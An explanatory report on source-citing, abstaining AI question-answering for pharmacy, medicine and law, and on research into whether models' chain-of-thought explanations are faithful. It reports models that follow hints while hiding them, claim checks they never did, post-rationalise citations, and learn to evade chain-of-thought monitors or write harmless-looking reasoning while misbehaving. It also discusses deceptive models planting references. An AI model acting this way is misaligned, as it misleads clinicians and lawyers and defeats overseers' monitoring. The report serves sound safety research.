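# Source-grounded, cite-or-abstain designs for high-stakes AI, and how far they reduce reliance on model self-explanation

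## What is a cite-or-abstain system, and where did the design come from?

A cite-or-abstain system is a question-answering program, built around an AI language model, that must cite a supporting source for every claim and decline to answer when its documents contain no such source. Developers offer the design for law, medicine and public administration, where people act on the answers and someone is accountable for them. Its appeal is that a lawyer or nurse can open the cited page and check whether it supports the answer, without having to trust the model's own account of how it reached that answer.

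A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It answers a question by predicting the text that would follow it. Researchers call what the model retains from training its parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model cannot look up where a fact in this knowledge came from, and it sometimes produces fluent but false statements, called hallucinations.

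*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a process in which a retriever finds relevant documents and the model drafts its answer from them, often with citations in the text. RAG alone does not make a cite-or-abstain system. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026), a paper on tax compliance, identifies two gaps in ordinary RAG. The answer may not show which source supports which claim, and many systems are designed to always respond, even when the search found little of use. The cite-or-abstain rule is meant to close both gaps.

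### A question about a dose

In a survey of community pharmacists, 98% said they often consult a reference about dosage and administration (*Exploring the Use of Mobile Health Applications in Palestinian Community Pharmacy Practice*). Pharmacists can now also get drug information from AI tools, according to Pharmacy Times (2026).

Suppose a pharmacist asks for the recommended starting dose of WAKIX, a narcolepsy drug, in adults. The question comes from *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test set built from 700 drug labels with the help of assessors at the US Food and Drug Administration. The label lists a starting dose of 8.9 mg once daily for adults, which prescribers may increase after seven days to at most 17.8 mg. A cite-or-abstain system would answer "8.9 mg once daily" and link to that passage.

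The link is called a citation, and it supports a claim, which is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check separately against a source. If the system also mentions the 17.8 mg maximum, that is a second claim and needs its own support, even though the same passage supplies it. In human review, the pharmacist reads the passage and then accepts, corrects or discards the answer.

Another question in the same set asks how to monitor BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, in patients taking a drug called New Day. The label does not mention BNP. Xiong and colleagues created such questions by inserting a medical term into a clinical-sounding template and confirming with a text search that the term appears nowhere in the label. For these questions the system lacks sufficient context, meaning retrieved text that contains enough to answer the question, so it should abstain. Wen, Yao and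 colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as a model's refusal to provide an answer. A cite-or-abstain system has a narrower ground for refusing, because it must withhold any answer that no document in its collection supports, even if the model has a good answer in its parametric knowledge. The pharmacist therefore learns only about the documents from a refusal, and the answer may exist in another reference.

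With no documents attached, the model answers the same dose question with "8.9 mg once daily". It adds that adults usually begin on a low dose of this drug and that the dose rises after a week if needed, so the starting figure is 8.9 mg. This reasoning is a self-explanation, meaning any text a model produces about why or how it reached its answer. Self-explanations include the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many models write before the final answer. The dose is right, but the pharmacist has nothing to check it against, and the explanation would read much the same if the figure were wrong.

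*Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* compares GPT-4o's answers with and without passages from LiverTox, a reference work on drugs that harm the liver. With the passages, the model gave phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, a likelihood score of A, meaning a well-known cause of liver injury, and named the sections it drew on. Without them, it gave a D and explained that this meant a probable but rare cause. Despite its tidy explanation, the second answer is wrong, and only someone who already knew the right score or looked it up would notice.

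Asking a model for better explanations is not enough, because an explanation can be convincing without being accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They add that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Models vary in how much their answers depend on the chain of thought they write, and on some tasks the written reasoning comes after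 the answer is already determined.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

The same distinction applies to citations, where it is easier to miss. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* with a simple question about the capital of Germany. The system retrieves one document that says the capital is Berlin and another that says Berlin has the best night-life, then answers "Berlin".

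Citation correctness means that the cited passage supports the claim. A link to the first document passes and a link to the night-life document fails, although both contain the word "Berlin". Anyone who can read the two passages can check this.

Citation faithfulness is whether the model relied on the cited passage when it produced the claim. Suppose the system answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have learned it in training and attached the document because it seemed to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which one happened. Wallat and colleagues formally define a citation linking a statement *s* to a document *a* as faithful if the system retrieved *a*, *a* supports *s*, and *a* had a causal influence on *s*. Every faithful citation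 is therefore correct, but a citation can be correct without being faithful.

Wallat and colleagues also class citations that a model writes along with its answer as a kind of self-explanation, which complicates the claim that cite-or-abstain designs remove the need to rely on it. Such a citation suggests that the answer came from the cited source, but a reviewer can check only whether the source supports the answer. For a starting dose, that check seems to be enough, because if the label gives 8.9 mg, it hardly matters to the patient whether the model read the label or remembered the dose. But Wallat and colleagues argue that in legal search or medical questions, where the documents are complex and support may itself be difficult to check, one needs to know whether the model used what it cites.

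### Mistakes and deceit

These examples all assume a benign deployment, in which neither the model nor an attacker is trying to deceive the user. Things can still go wrong. The search can miss the right passage, the model can misread a table, the label on file can be last year's, or the pharmacist can be in a hurry. An organisation can estimate how often such mistakes occur by checking a sample of answers. Deception makes that estimate unreliable, because the model or attacker can choose the cases in which the check will fail.

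Planted or "poisoned" documents show why this is a separate question. If someone adds a forged drug label to the collection, the system may quote it accurately and actually rely on it. The citation is correct and faithful, but the dose is still wrong. Controlling what enters the collection helps, but that is a security measure and not part of citation. A deliberately deceptive model is a different problem, because it could select genuine passages to mislead the reviewer, or even create its own evidence. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) noted in *WebGPT* that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. They thought the risk from their own system was very low, since it could only send searches and follow existing links. Finding out whether citations would still be reliable with a deceptive model would take different evidence from the error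 rates of ordinary systems.

### Origins, 2021 to 2023

The design began with WebGPT, as a solution to a labelling problem. OpenAI wanted to train a model on human judgements of long answers, but people find it very hard to judge whether a paragraph on an unfamiliar subject is accurate. They can much more easily judge whether a given set of sources supports it, so Nakano and colleagues made the model collect sources.

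OpenAI further trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to operate a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll, and quote extracts from pages, which the program saved with each page's title and domain name. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved extracts and wrote its answer. The training data consisted of about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one scored highest by a second model trained to predict the raters' preferences. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

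WebGPT cited its sources but rarely abstained. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for popular misconceptions, GPT-3 with a cautious prompt replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT almost always attempted an answer and sometimes quoted a very poor source. When asked about dreams and wishes, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues identified two dangers that persist in the design. Their training rewarded references that raters found convincing, even if these didn't represent the evidence fairly. Citations also made the answers look more authoritative, which could encourage over-reliance, the acceptance of a system's advice when it is wrong.

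DeepMind's GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, added the option to refuse a few months later. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google Search. The software could restrict the model to text from the retrieved page while it was quoting, and with this restriction on, it could not invent a quotation. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to establish it. A separate model learned to score answers from these ratings, and the system replied "I don't know" when the best answer scored below a set threshold.

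GopherCite's answers met both standards 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% on a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined roughly the lowest-scoring third of questions, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. The samples were small, little more than a hundred questions each, but they show clearly enough the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Coverage, the share of questions the system answers, fell to about 70%. Selective risk, the error rate among the questions it does answer, fell from 20% to 10% on the factual set. Per hundred factual questions, the system gave about 13 fewer bad answers but also withheld about 17 good ones.

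GopherCite wrote its claim before its quotation, and although it had the retrieved text available throughout, nothing forced it to base the claim on that text. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not try to guarantee that the evidence was the reason for the claim. A supported claim can also be false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. On TruthfulQA, 59% of its answers counted as plausible and supported, but only 22% as truthful and informative. The quoting rule is partly responsible, because few people write that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, which leaves a system that must quote with little to support the true answer.

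In the same period, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google (2021) proposed a standard for when a passage supports a statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* calls this standard Attributable to Identified Sources. Its main test is whether a typical listener would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*," where *s* is the statement and *P* is the passage offered for it. The statement must first make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" can't be judged because it doesn't say who or when, so Rashkin and colleagues have the judge fill in the context, for example that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release as November 1968 then supports the statement, even though the reader has to calculate his age. They left the quality of the source to other measures,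 so a statement can fully meet the standard even if its source is unreliable.

Human judges are slow and expensive, and by 2023 commercial products such as Bing Chat and Perplexity were answering the public with citations. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark to score citations automatically. It has 3,000 questions from three existing datasets and divides its sources into passages of 100 words, short enough for a person to verify. The scoring relies on an entailment check, an automatic test of whether a passage implies a claim. ALCE applies it to whole sentences, which is coarser than claim by claim, and derives two measures:

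- Citation recall is 1 for a sentence if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, taken together, imply it. Otherwise it is 0.
- Citation precision looks at each citation in turn. A citation scores 0 if the sentence lacks full support to begin with, or if the passage does not support the sentence alone and the others support it just as well without it.

On questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", about half the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked complete support from the passages they cited. Those models are long out of date, but one comparison is still useful. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, Gao and colleagues let ChatGPT answer without any documents and then had a search program attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as accurate as those written with documents (38% against 40% on the benchmark's measure), but citation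 recall dropped from 74% to 27%. ALCE counted the sentences behind that 27% as properly supported, even though ChatGPT had seen none of the passages when it wrote them.

ALCE became the common benchmark. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, found nine studies that had reused it and only one other benchmark that had been used more than once. ALCE scores fluency, correctness and citations, but not abstention. Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, tested citations on long documents and found that evidence quality predicted answer quality for simple answers but not for complex ones, for which models struggled to find evidence. Current systems usually combine citation and abstention. Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard-RAG*, instruct a model that answers housing-law questions to use only the retrieved sources, cite them, and otherwise return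 a standard refusal. *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, has a "quote-or-abstain contract" that requires a supporting sentence before the system gives any answer.

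## How far can a model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

Nobody can tell whether a self-explanation is faithful just by reading it, so researchers change something in the prompt, the reasoning or the model and see what happens to the answer. Most of these tests concern the chain of thought. The results consistently show that written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer, but estimates of how often this happens vary widely.

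### What a faithful chain of thought requires

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for a chain of thought. They require it to identify the factors that mattered and describe correctly how those factors led to the answer, but not to report every calculation inside the model. In their main example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It uses Pythagoras's theorem to find the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

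- Causal relevance means that each step contributes to the answer. If someone replaces "the third side is 13 cm" with its negation and the model still answers 30 cm, the step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence means that the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model that switches to 32 cm and presents the figure as its own sum fails this condition.
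- Completeness means that the text discloses every critical cause. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combines addition with a kind of lookup table for numbers of about that size. Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits and left out the table.
- Soundness means that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or law. If the model calculates the third side as 16 cm and then adds 13 cm in the next line, the written steps do not lead to its answer.

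Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they concede that an accurate report of bad reasoning would be faithful and unsound. Soundness therefore fits awkwardly with the other three. It is, however, the only condition a reader can check from the text alone, because the others concern what caused the answer, and finding that out takes an experiment.

### Hints, reordered options and deleted steps

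In 2023 Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct choice always had the same letter, such as B. The models then often picked B on the new question too. When B was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for it and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

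Most later work uses a more direct version, the hint test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". They count only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, because the hint presumably caused the switch, and measure how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Both are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

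Another group of tests interferes with the reasoning itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If the model already gives its final answer halfway through, it probably settled on that answer before writing the rest. They cautioned that reasoning written after the fact can still be accurate, and that reasoning that affects the answer can still leave things out. They also found that faithfulness on this measure rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this result came from a single family of models. A large model may also not need the steps to answer an easy question.

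Researchers can also alter a step instead of cutting it, but this seems to make the reasoning look more faithful than it is. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, chains of two to six lookups among invented facts. When they changed an intermediate result in the text and let the model continue, the final answer changed to match in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text alone and replaced the model's activations at that step, the numbers the network computes as it processes the words, with those from a run in which the step had a different result. The answer changed to match in 76.9% of cases. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate was 54.8% overall, falling from 68% on two-step questions to 30% on six-step ones. These puzzles are very hard to solve without working step by step, so the figures are probably higher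 than they would be on questions whose answers a model partly remembers.

### Results for 2026 models

Anthropic has reported in recent system cards, which are published documents about a model's safety tests, that its newer models rarely follow hints and that the test therefore no longer works. In one card it wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 rerun of Chen and colleagues' experiment, disputes this. A researcher designed the rerun, and an automated system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran it on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 series. Every model still followed some incorrect hints. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed them comparatively often and rarely mentioned them.

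All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a model that switches to the correct answer may have worked it out on a second try without using the hint. After the researcher dropped questions that a model sometimes got right unaided, the gap was 19 points.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Chen and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness at 39%, while Chua and Evans, using their own set of hints, put it at 59%. In the rerun, R1 scored well above 39% when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the transcripts, but close to 39% when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same ones. Outsiders can't run the test properly on the newest closed models, because the developers release only a summary of the reasoning.

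*Lie to Me* (2026) compares the reasoning that open-weight models write before answering, which anyone running them can inspect, with the answers they then give the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of them.

### Ordinary questions

Few real prompts contain a planted hint, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to plain factual questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared, so the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. Fifteen models answered each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful only if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at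 least 50 percentage points and the errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, denied that the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, it should have said yes, but it mostly said no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, and a user would normally ask only one of the questions.

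The rates were much lower than one would expect from hint tests. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, so differences among the lowest rates mean little. They also acknowledge another possible cause: a question's wording affects which facts a model recalls. This could explain many of the flagged pairs, but not the median of 18% in which the model cited the same facts both times and changed the argument.

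The method catches only reasoning that leads to a wrong answer on one side of the pair. In a second experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues looked at correct answers to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but it had not carried out that examination. In a fresh conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

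### Medical questions

Medical researchers rely on a model's chain of thought more than most researchers do. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, posted between April 2024 and June 2025, by how heavily they relied on it as an explanation. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument would fail if the reasoning text were unfaithful, for example because the researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading it. The same was true of 14 of 35 medical papers (40%) and 3 of 13 law and finance papers (23%). These counts are small, but they also checked the classifications in these fields by hand.

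There is far less research on whether medical explanations deserve this trust. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed the available tests and called faithfulness the weakest dimension. They found one clinical study that removes information to see whether it mattered. At least two now exist, both from 2026 and both on MedQA, a set of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam.

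*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed in only 10% to 12% of cases, which they took as a sign that many steps had no causal role in producing the answer.

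That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. In the example Afolabi and colleagues print, a baby is brought in with "recurrent bacterial infections". Blanking those words leaves a sentence saying that he has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, so a good doctor wouldn't change the diagnosis either. They also report that blanking helped more often than it harmed, correcting 31% of ChatGPT's wrong answers and spoiling 5% of its right ones. But ChatGPT had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so more answers got worse than better, and accuracy fell from 92% to 90%.

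A second experiment repeated the positional trick from 2023, using three worked examples in which B was always correct. The trick had almost no effect, with the models wrongly choosing B on only 1% or 2% of questions. Newer models may therefore no longer have this weakness, at least on exam questions of this kind.

Hints were another matter. With the line "Hint: the correct answer is B" (or another wrong letter) in the prompt, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time:

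| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Explanations that mention the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 0% |

The hint reads almost like an instruction, so it is not very surprising that the models followed it. They also had only two to four sentences for their reasoning, and mentions of the hint were identified by keyword search. Even so, the result matters for clinical use, because a doctor who types a mistaken guess into the prompt could get it back with a medical justification and no sign that the guess was the reason. Claude mentioned the hints more often, but this did not make it more accurate. It followed wrong hints about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned them.

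Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the models' answers to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical advice. On a five-point scale, the physicians gave ChatGPT the highest score for medical accuracy (4.03) and Gemini the lowest (3.49). The laypeople found Gemini the easiest to understand and ChatGPT the hardest, and they trusted all three about equally. These ratings measure how good an answer looks to a reader, so they concern plausibility, not faithfulness. They suggest, though, that patients would have trouble telling better answers from worse ones.

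The second study, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), tested six models on 150 questions. Each model answered and listed clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers then repeated each question with one listed concept deleted at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. For a question about a newborn with a heart defect, a cleft palate and a small jaw, GPT-4o-mini cited the heart defect and the cleft palate. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the cleft palate and small jaw did not.

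The paper's title refers to its finding that correct answers depended less on the cited concepts than wrong ones did. Deletions changed the answer 21.2% of the time when it had been correct and 39.8% when it had been wrong. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so any change to the input is more likely to alter them. One of the six models, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs with nothing deleted. The researchers didn't test the effect of deleting an irrelevant phrase, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

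In the same paper, pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Some of that gap may come from different wording for the same idea. Still, a clinician who consults two models should not assume that they agree for the same reasons.

### Does silence about a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model computes many things in parallel and has to compress them into a short text, so it will leave out some causes even if everything it writes is accurate. On three small models, the usual hint test labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful. In another test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced those same chains with three dots, and the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings,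 and in as many as 60%. In these cases the reasoning had affected the answer, although it never mentioned the hint.

They also gave the models more chances to mention it. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer in *n* runs and mentions the hint in *c* of them. The chance that at least one of *k* runs drawn from these mentions it is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With the hint about a Stanford professor, this reached almost 90% for one model after 16 runs, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in the formatting or in a data field, extra runs hardly helped the small models at all.

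In their most direct experiment, they removed the hint from the question but kept the chain of thought that the model had written while the hint was there. If *x* is the plain question, *c* the ordinary chain of thought and *c*ₕ the one written under the hint, the effect that passes through the reasoning is

*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

where *p* is the probability of the hinted answer. For the professor hint, this was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even in chains of thought that never mention the professor. The hint had shaped the argument, and the argument then moved the answer.

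This is good evidence against treating the chain of thought as mere decoration, as some accounts of the hint tests nearly do. The automatic judge used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of those that people found, but the other tests gave similar results when Zaman and Srivastava kept only chains without any of the hint's words. Still, the distinction is little help to someone deciding whether to act on an answer. A clinician reads one explanation, not sixteen, and if it omits the deciding reason, calling it incomplete does not make the omission easier to spot.

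### Reading the reasoning for signs of trouble

Imperfect reasoning text can still expose mistakes. Arcuschin and colleagues consider it more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. A pharmacist who sees a model confuse milligrams with micrograms has reason to reject the dose, even if the text doesn't fully describe the model's computation. If she finds no mistake, the dose could still be wrong.

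Developers make a similar case for monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that for most practical purposes the reasoning need not be faithful, as long as an observer can detect the relevant behaviour from the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The argument is strongest for difficult tasks, where a model may need to write out intermediate steps to reach the answer. Many questions to a reference system, however, are simple lookups that a model could answer without written reasoning.

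Monitoring may also be getting harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. These results come largely from tests that instruct the model to hide something, so they provide little evidence about benign deployments. But training could affect those too. Barez and colleagues describe work in which Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and the models learned to write harmless-looking text while still misbehaving. OpenAI says it therefore tries not to put strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought.

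## Can a source that a person can check replace a faithful explanation?

If a model's account of its reasoning is unreliable, one response is to do without it. A pharmacist who can check a dose against the drug label doesn't need to know how the model arrived at the dose. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) extends this idea to AI advice in general. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the person verify the recommendation, and that for a single decision this help matters more than whether the explanation is faithful.

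### The maze argument

Their main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI system answers yes. Without an explanation, she must trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws a path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. It doesn't matter how the system found the path. She can reject its mistakes and solve only those mazes herself, so the two together can do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This is possible even if the system is wrong more often than she is.

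The check can only confirm that the maze has a solution, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. It also fails if the question changes slightly. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person must find the one with the shortest route. A path to one exit proves that she can reach it, but not that the other routes are longer. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would restore the benefit. Even then, she would have to trust that the system had not overlooked a shorter path.

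Their evidence is a table of 29 results from studies in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. In five of them, the explanation allowed verification and the team achieved complementary performance, while in 21 neither was true. The other three are unclear, because people did just as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score. Most of the 21 used feature importance, which shows the inputs that weighed most in a prediction, such as a defendant's age in a forecast of reoffending.

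The split is suspiciously clean, given that Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the studies had reported their results. The boundary isn't obvious, since written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts appear on both sides of it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions. This result fits the theory but doesn't test whether verifiable explanations are the exception.

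Guo and colleagues nevertheless reject the general claim. They argue that verifiability makes an explanation useful only if the explanation directly reveals the fact in question, and that other information can help indirectly. For instance, a note that a model is often wrong might lead a doctor to give more weight to her own examination. They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Fok and Weld list among the failures. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, although nobody can verify from a few highlighted words that a review is fake. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so most of the gain may not have come from what the highlights revealed.

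This dispute matters less for cite-or-abstain systems, because quoted sources can meet both standards. Fok and Weld make an exception for short factual answers with an extract from a trusted source. If a system answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. In their contrasting example, a system calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review later calls the film terrible in a passage the system did not highlight.

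On this view, post-rationalisation is harmless in the Einstein case, because the sentence settles the question whether or not the model used it. A faithful explanation can be useless, as with the full list of weights in a large linear model, which describes exactly how the model made a prediction but which nobody could use to check whether the prediction is right. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, add that a faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer does not ensure that a doctor will reject the answer.

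### The three links of a grounded answer

Most legal and clinical answers are less simple than "Ulm". They combine several claims to reach a conclusion about a particular person, and such an answer is well founded only if three links hold:

- Support: each cited passage supports the claim attached to it.
- Inference: the claims, taken together, imply the conclusion.
- Completeness: the system found the right sources, and no source that would change the answer is missing.

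An example from *Position*, a paper on legal hallucinations (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), shows how a source that a person can check differs from a faithful explanation. Someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. A system answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure.

A person can check in a minute whether a source supports a claim. For example, the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) is a real source, and its text requires a notice of appeal within 30 days after entry of the judgment.

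The inference fails because the same sentence makes the limit subject to exceptions in three other provisions, and one of these, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days if a US agency is a party. To notice the mistake, she has to read past the number, look up the exceptions and recognise the department as a US agency. The citation only gives her a place to start. A system that found the 60-day rule would still have to work out the deadline from the date of judgment, and neither date appears in the rule. For example, if the court entered judgment on March 2, the period ends on May 1.

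Completeness is even harder to check. Rule 4(a)(4) can delay the start of the period if someone has filed certain motions after the judgment, so she needs to know whether anyone did. She also needs to know that the text is current. This rule lists its exceptions, but an old statute does not mention the amendment that later replaced it, and a court's opinion does not mention the later case that overruled it. More citations cannot prove that nothing is missing, so the only thorough check is to repeat the search. Lack and colleagues similarly point out that tools that summarise research articles do not identify the literature a researcher has missed.

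The mistake would do no harm if she filed within 30 days, but if she asked on day 40, she might give up an appeal she could still make. The opposite mistake, telling someone in a private dispute that he has 60 days, could make him lose the case. In *Keith Bowles, Petitioner v. Harry Russell, Warden* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a late notice of appeal fails even if the person relied on a judge's order. The judge had allowed 17 days where the rule permits 14, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*. A court is unlikely to be more lenient with someone who relied on an AI system's deadline.

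A citation makes it easy to check only whether the source supports the answer. That check is nearly enough for the starting dose of a drug, because the answer is a sentence on the label and the label is the authoritative source. If a pharmacist asks whether the dose suits a patient who takes four other medicines, she also has to check whether the system reasoned correctly from its sources and whether it missed any relevant ones. Whether a refusal is correct depends entirely on whether the system missed a relevant source. When it reports that no document supports an answer, it has no passage to cite, so the user can't confirm the refusal without searching for herself.

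### Legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that developers and researchers test whether each legal claim an AI system makes is warranted, not just supported. Warrant requires an authority, such as a statute, rule or court decision, that exists, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and circumstances, is current, has the legal status the system attributes to it, and supports the claim. Status matters because a dissenting opinion can be genuine and relevant without binding any court.

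They write warrant as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* and a context *k*, which includes the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The same authority can warrant the same claim in one context but not in another. For example, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) can warrant a 30-day answer in a dispute between two private parties, but not in one with the Department of Veterans Affairs. A test that checks only whether the citation exists and is on topic would pass the answer in both cases.

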